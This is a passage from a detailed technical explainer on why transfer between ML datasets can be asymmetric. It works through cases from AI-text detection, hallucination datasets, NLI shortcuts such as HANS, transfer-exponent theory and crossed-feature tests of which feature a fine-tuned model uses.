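The same study found a larger asymmetry between the counting datasets and five datasets of ordinary language, such as maths problems and trivia questions. Probes trained on ordinary language beat the constant guess on a counting dataset in 10 of 18 cases, while probes trained on counting beat it on ordinary language in none of 22. Each case uses the target dataset's own baseline, so the target's difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. But the cases aren't independent, because the same probe appears in several of them.

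Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on varied data has to use a signal for length that works across many kinds of prompt. In the counting data, the total length depends on a single number in the prompt, so the probe can use any signal that correlates with that number. They did not test this explanation.

The ordinary-language datasets were also larger, with 800 to 10,000 training examples instead of 301, but size probably doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer. On Llama, the researchers discarded more than a third of the answers in the smallest of these datasets because they were too long, which left about 500 examples. The probe trained on those 500 still beat the constant guess on both counting datasets. A direct test would be to cut an ordinary-language dataset to 301 examples, or to add different kinds of counting task to the training data while keeping its size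 fixed.

Even the successful direction recovered little. The probe from the 500-example dataset was wrong by about 100 tokens on each counting dataset, compared with 118 for the constant guess. Probes trained on the counting datasets themselves were wrong by 35 tokens for counting up and 4 for counting down. The recovered fractions are therefore 21% for counting up and 15% for counting down, with the subtractions reversed because lower error is better.

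Variety is also one of two explanations that Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, give for an asymmetry between two datasets of human and AI-written text. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers at least a dozen kinds of writing. The researchers trained four standard classifiers (not language models) on 30 measures of style, such as sentence length and vocabulary. These are the F1 scores for detecting AI-written text:

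| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

The classifiers trained on PAN dropped 19 to 30 points when tested on COLING, while those trained on COLING did about as well or better on PAN as they did on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues propose that COLING's variety teaches more robust rules, or that COLING is a harder test, but they tested neither explanation.

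There may be hardly any asymmetry to explain. If a share *p* of the texts is AI-written, a detector that labels everything "AI" gets an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is about 78 on PAN and 77 on COLING. All four transfers from PAN to COLING score below this baseline, and of the four in the other direction, only logistic regression beats it by more than two points. Even classifiers trained on COLING hardly worked on COLING. In a breakdown of 10,000 test texts, the best one recognised 98% of the AI-written texts but only 26% of the human ones. The achievable gain over the baseline is therefore only about three points, too small to calculate a meaningful recovered fraction. Balanced accuracy or AUROC might show a difference between the directions that F1 does not.

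The features may also be faulty. The PAN classifier relied most on part-of-speech entropy, which measures how varied the parts of speech in a text are. The paper gives averages of about 2.3 for PAN and 12.0 for COLING, but an entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 parts of speech, far more than any English tagger distinguishes. Either the published figure is wrong or the researchers calculated the feature differently for the two datasets. A difference in calculation could by itself make transfer from PAN to COLING fail.

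Torralba and Efros came closer to testing the effect of variety. They suspected that a dataset's images without cars might be too narrow a sample of the rest of the world, so they tested each detector on car images from its own dataset and images without cars from all six datasets. The average precision of car detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by between 16% and 20%. The ImageNet and Caltech101 detectors lost nothing. Torralba and Efros credit ImageNet's result to its wide range of images without cars, but they attribute Caltech101's to the dataset being too easy. The experiment shows that some datasets had unrepresentative images without cars, but not that more varied ones would have improved transfer, because nobody retrained a detector with them.

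### Annotation density

PsiloQA and RAGTruth are datasets of language model answers in which annotators or software have marked the made-up words. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, a small neural network trained on PsiloQA reached an AUROC of 0.744 on RAGTruth, while one trained on RAGTruth reached 0.634 on PsiloQA. Two other types of model showed the same pattern. The paper attributes this asymmetry to *annotation density*, the share of the training text that carries the positive label.

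AUROC avoids the problem with F1, but it doesn't correct for how difficult each dataset is. The network gets 0.840 when trained and tested on RAGTruth, and random guessing gets 0.5, so training on PsiloQA recovered 72% of the achievable gain on RAGTruth. The paper has no score for a network trained and tested on PsiloQA. If that score were also 0.84, training on RAGTruth would have recovered 39% of the achievable gain on PsiloQA, and the asymmetry would be large. If it were 0.69, the fraction would be 71% and there would be almost no asymmetry.

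Even if the asymmetry is real, density is only one possible explanation. PsiloQA could also be the more varied source, because its answers come from 11 language models and RAGTruth's come from six. But RAGTruth covers three tasks, while the part of PsiloQA used here covers only question answering.

The paper argues that density matters because PsiloQA's training set contains about three times as many made-up words as RAGTruth's, despite having a third as many examples. This estimate seems to come from multiplying the number of examples by the share of made-up words, which is correct only if the answers in both datasets are equally long. The training method also gave extra weight to the rarer label, so if density does matter, the reason is more likely to be the number of different made-up passages than their share of the text. Removing such passages from PsiloQA until it has as many as RAGTruth,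 and then retraining, would test this directly.

### A distance that depends on direction

The bound on target error from Ben-David and colleagues uses a distance that is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it cannot capture one direction being intrinsically harder. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proposes a measure called the transfer exponent, which can differ between the two directions.

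It uses excess error, meaning how much more often a rule is wrong than the best rule the model could have learned. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant *C*, every rule the model could learn satisfies:

*C* × (excess error on the source) ≥ (excess error on the target)^ρ

The smallest such ρ is the informative one. If ρ is 1, halving the source error halves the limit on the target error. If ρ is 2 and *C* is 1, a rule with an excess error of 1% on the source could have up to 10% on the target. To guarantee at most 1% on the target, its excess error on the source would have to be at most 0.01%. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) shows that *n* source examples help about as much as *n*^(1/ρ) target examples, so when ρ is 2, 10,000 source examples help about as much as 100 target examples.

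Hanneke and Kpotufe show how transfer can work better in one direction than the other even when both datasets follow the same labeling rule. Suppose every example is a point on a line, and the correct label is "yes" above zero and "no" below it. The model has to learn where to put the cut. In dataset B, the points are spread evenly. Dataset A has very few points just above zero and gradually more further up.

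A model trained on A can put the cut too high and still make few errors on A, because few of A's points lie between the correct cut and the model's. If the density of A's points grows in proportion to their distance from zero, a cut at 0.1 might get 1% of A's points wrong but 10% of B's. The exponent from A to B is then 2. A model trained on B has to place the cut accurately to do well on B, and an accurate cut also works on A, so the exponent in this direction is 1. For a text classifier, the equivalent of A would be a dataset with many clear cases and few borderline ones.

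This example has no shortcut, and Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that a single rule is best for both datasets. In a later paper, *Help Me Help You* (2024), they drop this assumption and ask how badly a rule could do on the target if its excess error on the source is at most ε. Suppose a model can recognise objects on the source equally well by shape or by background colour, but on the target the colour rule's error rate is at least 25 percentage points higher. The colour rule meets the limit on source error however small ε is, so the worst case stays at 25 points or more, and more source data of the same kind can't reduce it. In the other direction, the colour rule does badly on the training data, so a model that learns that data well won't use it.

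A few labelled target examples can rule out the colour rule, and the model can then use the large source dataset to refine the shape rule. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that in cases like this, using both datasets can work much better than using either one alone. This is one reason why fine-tuning a transferred model on a few target examples can work well even after transfer alone has failed.

Torralba and Efros had measured something close to an exponent for car detection by estimating how many of the target's own training images one image from another dataset could replace. One LabelMe image could replace 0.26 PASCAL images when testing on PASCAL, and one PASCAL image could replace 0.50 LabelMe images when testing on LabelMe. Each comparison uses a single test set, so difficulty can't be the cause of this asymmetry. They treated the replacement ratio as fixed, which means an exponent of 1.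 With a larger exponent, each source image could replace fewer target images as the dataset grew.

An exponent depends on the set of possible rules as well as on the pair of datasets, so changing the task or type of model can change which direction is easier. This seems to have happened with PASCAL and ImageNet. For car detection, training on PASCAL recovered 94% of the achievable gain on ImageNet, compared with 76% in the other direction. For deciding whether an image contains a car, the figures were 74% from PASCAL to ImageNet and 103% from ImageNet to PASCAL, so neither dataset is the better source in general.

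Nobody can calculate the exponent for a fine-tuned language model, because it depends on the worst rule the model could have learned. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their measures as unknown in advance and impractical to estimate. The theory explains why transfer can be asymmetric, but researchers still have to rely on the scores.

### Reading a two-by-two matrix

Suppose a researcher has trained one model on A and one on B, and tested both on both datasets.

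1. Check that each model clearly beats the baseline on its own dataset. If it doesn't, that dataset can't serve as a target.

2. For each direction, compare the transfer score with two others: the same model's in-domain score, and the score of the model trained on the target. Calderon and colleagues distinguish four cases, which these examples illustrate:

| In-domain score on the source | Transfer score | Model trained on the target | Interpretation |
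|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 80 | Transfer costs 5 points, and the other 10 points of the drop come from a harder target |
| 90 | 75 | 70 | The target is harder, and the transferred model beats one trained on it |
| 70 | 85 | 90 | The score rises because the target is easier, but transfer still costs 5 points |
| 70 | 85 | 80 | The transferred model beats both references, so there is no loss to explain |

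3. Calculate the recovered fraction in both directions, separately for each seed. If the two fractions differ by no more than the spread between seeds allows, treat transfer as symmetric.

4. If they do differ, check whether the difference survives another measure, such as balanced accuracy, AUROC or the ratio of error rates.

5. Look at the errors in the weaker direction, as after any failed transfer, to see whether a shortcut or a different label definition is the better candidate.

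6. Change one property of a source dataset at a time and retrain. Equalise the training sizes first, because that is the easiest change to make, then the label balance, then the suspected cue or the variety of the text. Rerun the model trained on the target as well if the change affects its training data, since its score is part of the recovered fraction. An explanation has passed a real test if removing the supposed cause brings the two recovered fractions closer together.

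## What does a successful transfer show?

A model can transfer well because it learned the task, or because both datasets contain the same shortcut. In the toy case with datasets A and B, suppose the irrelevant property matches the label in 90% of the examples in B instead of 50%. The task feature is still right 85% of the time in both datasets, so the irrelevant property now predicts the label better in both, and a model trained on either one relies on it.

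| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A (follows the shortcut) | 95% | 90% |
| Trained on B (follows the shortcut) | 95% | 90% |
| A model that follows the task feature | 85% | 85% |

The recovered fraction is 100% in both directions, although neither trained model uses the task feature. A model that did use it would recover only 88% of the achievable gain on B and, as before, 78% on A, so a researcher comparing these models would give the lowest rank to the only one that does the task. To expose the shortcut, the researcher needs a third dataset in which the irrelevant property no longer matches the label.

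### Artefacts that SNLI and MultiNLI share

SNLI and MultiNLI come close to this case. Gururangan and colleagues found that they share several annotation artefacts, which are patterns that crowd workers leave in a dataset. Besides the negative words discussed earlier, the length of a hypothesis helps to predict its label in both, though less so in MultiNLI. Other artefacts differ between the two, such as the words associated with entailment, which include "outdoors" in SNLI, whose premises describe photographs, and "some" and "sometimes" in MultiNLI.

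In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) measured how much of this carries over by training a small neural network on hypotheses alone and testing it on other datasets. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the three labels, so guessing gets 0.5. The makers of the JOCI dataset generated its hypotheses automatically and asked people only to judge them.

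| Trained on hypotheses from | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| MultiNLI | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

By these figures, the network trained on SNLI recovered 58% of the achievable gain on MultiNLI, and the one trained on MultiNLI recovered 42% of it on SNLI. A full model could therefore transfer between these datasets partly by using the hypothesis alone. SNLI's artefacts did not help on JOCI, and MultiNLI's were slightly misleading there.

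Zhang and colleagues then trained a network on both sentences but gave less weight to examples whose label was easy to predict from the hypothesis alone. Each example's weight was roughly 1/P(*y*|*h*), where P(*y*|*h*) is the probability of its label *y* given its hypothesis *h*. At the settings that best neutralised the artefacts, the weighting lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 54.5% for transfer from SNLI to MultiNLI, and from 68.5% to 61.4% in the other direction. This suggests that about seven points of each transfer score came from shared artefacts. Uneven weighting also uses the training data less efficiently, which could explain some of the loss. But a general loss of ability should have lowered accuracy on every dataset, and the network trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI.

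A better target is a dataset on which a hypothesis-only model fails. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MultiNLI. It scored between 29% and 33% on the three parts of a new dataset, ANLI, which is no better than guessing among three labels. A RoBERTa model that read both sentences scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, but 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the parts of ANLI. RoBERTa's ANLI scores exaggerate its weakness, because people wrote the dataset's examples specifically to fool NLI models.

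*Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020) pooled examples from several existing datasets. A hypothesis-only model scored slightly below the 47.1% majority baseline on the pooled test set, and BERT was the only full model to exceed 60%. Some neural networks that did much better on SNLI than a classifier with hand-crafted features did worse than it on the pooled set. These aren't pure transfer scores, because the experiment used pooled validation data to decide when to stop training, which should have helped the models.

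#### Looking for shared shortcuts before training

Researchers can look for shared shortcuts without training a model. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, score each simple feature, such as a word or the length of the hypothesis, by how far its link to a label departs from chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

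Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is a third in NLI with balanced labels. If a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses and 45% of them are contradictions, z is 7.8. A feature with a high z for the same label in both datasets may be a shared shortcut. Because z grows with n, a very common word can have a high z even if it barely predicts the label, so p̂ matters too. The method also tests only the features that somebody has listed.

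Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write new examples in the style of SNLI. They then filtered out examples containing the most biased features, which removed about 85% of the output. A synthetic dataset from a generator trained on the source is therefore a poor choice of target, because it can accidentally share the source's shortcuts.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

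Some shortcuts involve both sentences, so a hypothesis-only model can't detect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They described three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one above it, and counted the MultiNLI training pairs that fit or break each one:

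| The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | A pair where the rule fails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of it (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

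The overlap rule is right for 89% of the MultiNLI pairs it applies to. It seems to be even more reliable in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the labels are equally common, about 96% of such pairs are entailments. These figures are close to the 90% and 95% in the toy case, but the rule covers only about 3% of SNLI and less than 1% of MultiNLI, so a model could always follow it and lose almost no accuracy on either test set.

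McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, to expose the rule. Every pair has complete word overlap, and the rule is wrong for exactly half of them. The researchers trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI. All four were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it was not. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of pair, such as those with clauses that follow "if", where it scored 49%, but it was wrong on every pair that swaps subject and object.

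The models' errors on HANS were nearly all on examples where the answer was not entailment. The dataset's difficulty doesn't explain this. HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too, but crowd workers, who averaged 76%, were almost equally accurate whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, most models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed (84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the added pairs). But this success, like any other, could come from a shortcut. When the researchers left out the added pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, and kept those in which it doesn't, BERT scored 0% on the kind they had left out. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means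 "not entailment".

### How a few counterexamples helped pretrained models

Later models did better on HANS without any HANS-like additions. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several on MultiNLI, with five seeds each:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
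| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

One might conclude that pretraining had taught these models to ignore word overlap. Tu and colleagues argue instead that it made them better at learning from the rare training examples that break the rule. They found 727 pairs in MultiNLI that aren't entailments even though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a stricter criterion.)

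To test this, they removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most of the pretrained models were near chance once they had removed 6.4% of the data. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The experiment supports their explanation, but 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

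A second experiment tested the effect of a much smaller group of counterexamples. BERT was trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, then tested on PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. It scored 45.9% on PAWS after training on the Quora pairs and several related datasets. Removing 228 counterexamples from the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it to 44.3%.

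Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when in-domain accuracy levels off can therefore give worse transfer results than longer training would. Researchers can avoid this without checking results on the target dataset by deciding in advance to train for longer.

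These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest BERT model had only 340 million parameters, but they still help in interpreting a successful transfer. A good score on HANS may mean only that the source dataset had enough counterexamples to the overlap rule. It doesn't show that the model would avoid a shortcut for which the source dataset had no counterexamples, or that it would do well on other tests. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% on HANS after training on MultiNLI, but only 39.5% on PAWS after training on the Quora questions. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples like those in each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 examples.

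### Does success on one dataset predict success on another?

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with newer models. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, three of OLMo2 and one of SmolLM on SNLI or MultiNLI, using LoRA and at most 128 examples. Then they tested each model on seven other datasets: whichever of SNLI and MultiNLI it hadn't trained on, plus WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to), SciTail (science exam questions), RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. They removed neutral pairs and had the models answer "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise. These are average accuracies over three runs after training on 128 SNLI examples:

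| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% | 62.6% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% | 76.3% |

OPT 30B scores 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, so a researcher who tested it on only one of them would report a success or a failure depending on which they chose. The choice of target dataset also affects which model looks better. OPT 30B scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 32B on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS.

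#### Partial correlation

The average scores don't show whether a model that succeeds on one target also tends to succeed on another. A generally stronger model scores higher on every test set, so scores on any two test sets are correlated. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by comparing checkpoints of the same model and controlling for the in-domain score.

They tested each model at many checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each target, they fitted a curve that predicts the transfer score from the in-domain score at the same checkpoint. The residual is the actual transfer score minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means that the checkpoint transferred better than its in-domain score would suggest. The partial correlation between two targets is the correlation between their residuals.

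This invented example has four checkpoints and two targets, X and Y, and uses straight lines for the predictions:

| In-domain score | Score on X | Predicted | Residual | Score on Y | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 73 | 68 | +5 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 73 | 76 | −3 |

The scores on X and Y rise together, with a correlation of +0.82. Once the general improvement is removed, the residuals have a correlation of −0.67, so checkpoints that do better than expected on X tend to do worse than expected on Y.

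#### Correlations that change sign

Boglioni and colleagues found no pattern that held across models. With MultiNLI as the training set, better-than-expected transfer to SNLI went with better transfer to PAWS for SmolLM (partial correlation +0.78) but with worse transfer to PAWS for OLMo2 32B (−0.88). The correlations were not consistently stronger for larger models or for any one training dataset.

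The paper reports that SmolLM was more consistent than OPT 2.7B, the OPT model closest to it in size. The results for training on MultiNLI support this, as the 21 correlations given for each model average 0.61 for SmolLM and 0.02 for OPT. SmolLM's correlations were all positive after training on MultiNLI, but many were negative after training on SNLI, where the averages are 0.12 for SmolLM and 0.14 for OPT. SmolLM's greater consistency may therefore depend on the training data as much as on the model.

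#### How far to trust the correlations

With 128 training examples, some models barely learned the source task. OLMo2 13B scored only 61.2% on MultiNLI after training on it, so its transfer scores are little evidence of what models learn from MultiNLI. OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points over three runs. Two runs near 96% and one near 53% would produce that spread, and the average would not describe a typical run.

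Such a small training set also gives a model little chance to learn rare patterns. At the rate Tu and colleagues found in MultiNLI, 128 examples would contain fewer than 0.4 full-overlap counterexamples on average. These experiments therefore can't show how a model behaves after training on all of MultiNLI, which contains hundreds of these counterexamples and also gives the model far more opportunity to learn the shortcut.

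The paper compares every accuracy with a chance level of 50% rather than a majority baseline. The two are the same for HANS, which has equal numbers of each answer. For RTE, the majority baseline is 52.7% if the test set is the 277-pair one described earlier. According to the appendix, the researchers removed neutral pairs, but it doesn't give the balance of the remaining labels. If 60% of the PAWS pairs had the same label, OPT's 49.7% would be about ten points below the majority baseline.

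Unequal label balance could also distort the correlations. Suppose "Yes" is the right answer for 60% of the pairs in one target and 40% in another. A checkpoint with a stronger bias toward "No" will tend to lose accuracy on the first and gain it on the second. That would produce a negative correlation even if the checkpoint performed equally well on both kinds of text apart from this bias. Using balanced accuracy would reduce this problem.

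The correlations also depend on the shape of the prediction curve. For OPT 30B trained on MultiNLI, the partial correlation between SNLI and WNLI was +0.51 with the flexible curves the paper prefers and −0.87 with straight lines. The flexible curves fit better overall, but OPT 30B scored only 50.7% on WNLI, so the residuals there may be mostly noise. Checkpoints from the same run also have similar weights, so a run provides fewer independent observations than it has checkpoints.

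Finally, the study covers only NLI, while PAWS tests paraphrase, which is a slightly different task. "A dog is barking" follows from "A large dog is barking", but the two aren't paraphrases. Some of the failures on PAWS could therefore come from the difference in how the labels are defined.

The accuracies are stronger evidence than the correlations. OPT 30B's 36-point gap between MultiNLI and PAWS is far larger than the standard deviations across its runs, which are about four points. The case for testing on several targets doesn't depend on any of the partial correlations.

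### Effective robustness

The residuals also distinguish models that transfer unusually well from models that are simply better overall. Boglioni and colleagues note that Taori and colleagues had studied them in image classifiers in 2020, under the name effective robustness. Suppose models that score 90% in-domain usually score 75% on a certain target. A new model that scores 90% in-domain and 80% on the target has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that scores 95% and 80% may have none, if 80% is usual for models with that in-domain score.

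A positive value doesn't show why a model transfers well. The model may rely more heavily than others on a shortcut that works on both datasets, or its pretraining data may have included the target's test questions. The value also depends on which models the researcher used to fit the curve. If those models all use the same shortcut, the curve's prediction already includes its effect.

The prediction works because models with higher in-domain accuracy usually have higher transfer accuracy too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the pattern appears because many popular test sets don't change the shortcuts that would do harm, as in the toy case when the irrelevant property still works 90% of the time in B. If so, the pattern doesn't show that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a model that gained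 in-domain accuracy from a shortcut should lose accuracy only on test sets that change the shortcut.

Pooling test examples can also hide groups of similar examples for which higher in-domain accuracy does not go with higher transfer accuracy. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* used an automatic method to find such groups in widely used benchmarks. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. So a researcher who uses effective robustness should check that the usual positive relation holds for the target dataset and for the main kinds of example within it.

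### Success that comes from pretraining

A fine-tuned model may also transfer well because it could already do the task. SmolLM's results with different amounts of MultiNLI training data point this way:

| Training examples | MultiNLI (in-domain) | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58.5% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| 64 | 90.3% | 92.2% | 68.1% |
| 128 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 63.4% |

Going from 32 to 64 examples raised SmolLM's accuracy by 32 points on MultiNLI and 39 on SNLI. SmolLM had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the extra examples taught it what the question meant and how to answer. Thirty-two more examples seem too few to teach a model to recognise contradictions. If this explanation is right, the high SNLI score is evidence of what SmolLM learned in pretraining, and only weak evidence that MultiNLI is good training data.

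The HANS scores can be interpreted similarly. With 128 MultiNLI examples, SmolLM scored slightly above the 62.5% that BERT-base reached with the full training set, although SmolLM's sample probably contained no full-overlap counterexamples. SmolLM may have learned during pretraining that word order matters. Alternatively, 128 examples may have been too few to teach it the overlap rule, in which case more training could have lowered its score. Its HANS score fell between 64 and 128 examples, which fits the second explanation, but three runs are too few to be sure.

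The pretraining data may also have included the test questions. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting this and got inconclusive results for most models. They point out that the models would have scored much higher if they had memorised the entire test sets. Partial memorisation could still have raised some of the scores.

Testing the untuned model is the first step in separating these explanations, but a poor score doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model the task. SmolLM did badly even after 32 MultiNLI examples, when it probably already had most of the ability. A better comparison is the same model fine-tuned on a few dozen examples from a different source dataset. After 32 SNLI examples and none from MultiNLI, SmolLM scored 77.4% on MultiNLI and 66.0% on HANS. If several unrelated sources produce nearly the same transfer score, that score mostly reflects what the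 model learned in pretraining, and only the differences between the scores can be credited to the source data.

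## How can one tell which feature a fine-tuned model used?

A transfer score can't identify the feature a model used, because two natural datasets usually differ in many ways at once. SNLI and SICK differ in how annotators understood contradiction, how many pairs are neutral, how often "not" signals a contradiction, and whether the sentences are complete. If two datasets differ in ten properties, a low score could come from any one of them or any of the 1,013 combinations of two or more.

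*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, looks for features that depend on the choice of datasets. It trains a classifier on several datasets, then retrains it with each one left out. A feature's retention is the smallest ratio between its weight in a retrained classifier and its weight in the full one. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 when the first, second and third datasets are left out in turn. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, so it predicts malice mainly because of the third dataset.

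Low retention only hints at a shortcut, because a genuine sign of malice that occurs mostly in one dataset would also have low retention. A shortcut shared by all the datasets would have high retention. Examples in which the candidate features predict different labels give stronger evidence, and most of the methods below create or find such examples.

### Crossing two features

The most direct method is to make two features agree in the training data and disagree in the test data. The 2026 experiment with Spanish code and English prose, described earlier, used this design:

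| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

A model that labels Spanish prose X is classifying by language, and one that labels it Y is classifying by whether the text is code. For English code, Y indicates that the model used language, and X that it used whether the text is code. The prompt specified only that the answer be "X" or "Y", so it did not indicate which feature mattered.

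The author had a language model write the passages, using the same pool of topics for both labels so that topic couldn't predict the label. A second language model checked each passage for both features. The 37 features make 666 pairs, and 663 of them could fill all four cells of the grid. The author ran each of these 663 pairs in both arrangements (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gives 1,326 contests. The main results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

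#### The strength score

The margin of each contest is the log-odds of the answer that follows the first feature rather than the second, averaged over the two test cells. A log-odds of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

The author then gave each feature one number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths comes as close as possible to the measured margin. This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, and least squares finds the best fit. In this invented example with three features, the fitted strengths are 5 for language, −1 for code and −4 for formality:

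| Contest | Measured margin | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Language over code | 7 | 6 |
| Code over formality | 4 | 3 |
| Language over formality | 8 | 9 |

The 92.4% success rate mentioned earlier comes from leaving out one pair at a time, refitting the scores, and predicting the winner of the omitted pair. With probes instead of fine-tuning, the rate was 96.5%. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. The fine-tuning ranking was also fairly similar in four other models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

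The rankings for probes and fine-tuned models were less strongly correlated, at 0.63. A probe takes much less compute to train, but it does not reliably predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use.

#### Naming the intended feature

The author also tried prompts that named the feature to use, such as an instruction to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else. During fine-tuning, these prompts made the model rely more on the named feature in a large majority of cases, including most of those where it had previously favored another feature. But the model relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. The prompts had almost no effect on probes.

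Training with a bare "X or Y" prompt in a transfer experiment may therefore produce a shortcut that a clear task description would have prevented. Martin and Roger found that rewording a question made no difference, but they compared paraphrases of the same question, whereas the comparison here was between prompts that name a feature and prompts that don't.

#### Where the design can mislead

A model that gives the same answer to everything appears to follow language in one test cell and code in the other, so its average margin is about zero. Around 40% of fine-tuning runs on closely matched features collapsed to a constant answer. Some of those features may look closely matched only because the runs collapsed, so reporting the two cells separately is safer.

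The direction of the correlation can also affect which feature a model learns. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned to sort by mood, but when trained to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones, it learned to sort by confidence. A single strength score can't represent this reversal.

The author also thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. They spot-checked the results but did not review the code in detail. They are most concerned about the synthetic passages, which they also only spot-checked.

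Unlike a transfer score, a crossed test shows which feature the model used. But it compares only the features researchers have thought of, and real datasets rarely contain two perfectly matched features. In one experiment, the effect of adding counterexamples to the training data depended on their number, not their share of the dataset. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that a few hundred counterexamples can affect a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

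#### Can the model detect the losing feature?

A model might fail to use a feature because it favors another one or because it can't detect the feature. To separate these explanations, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, first trained models on each feature alone, then compared two features only in models that had learned both. They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones. In one task, the main verb of a training sentence ended in "-ing" if and only if the sentence contained the word "the".

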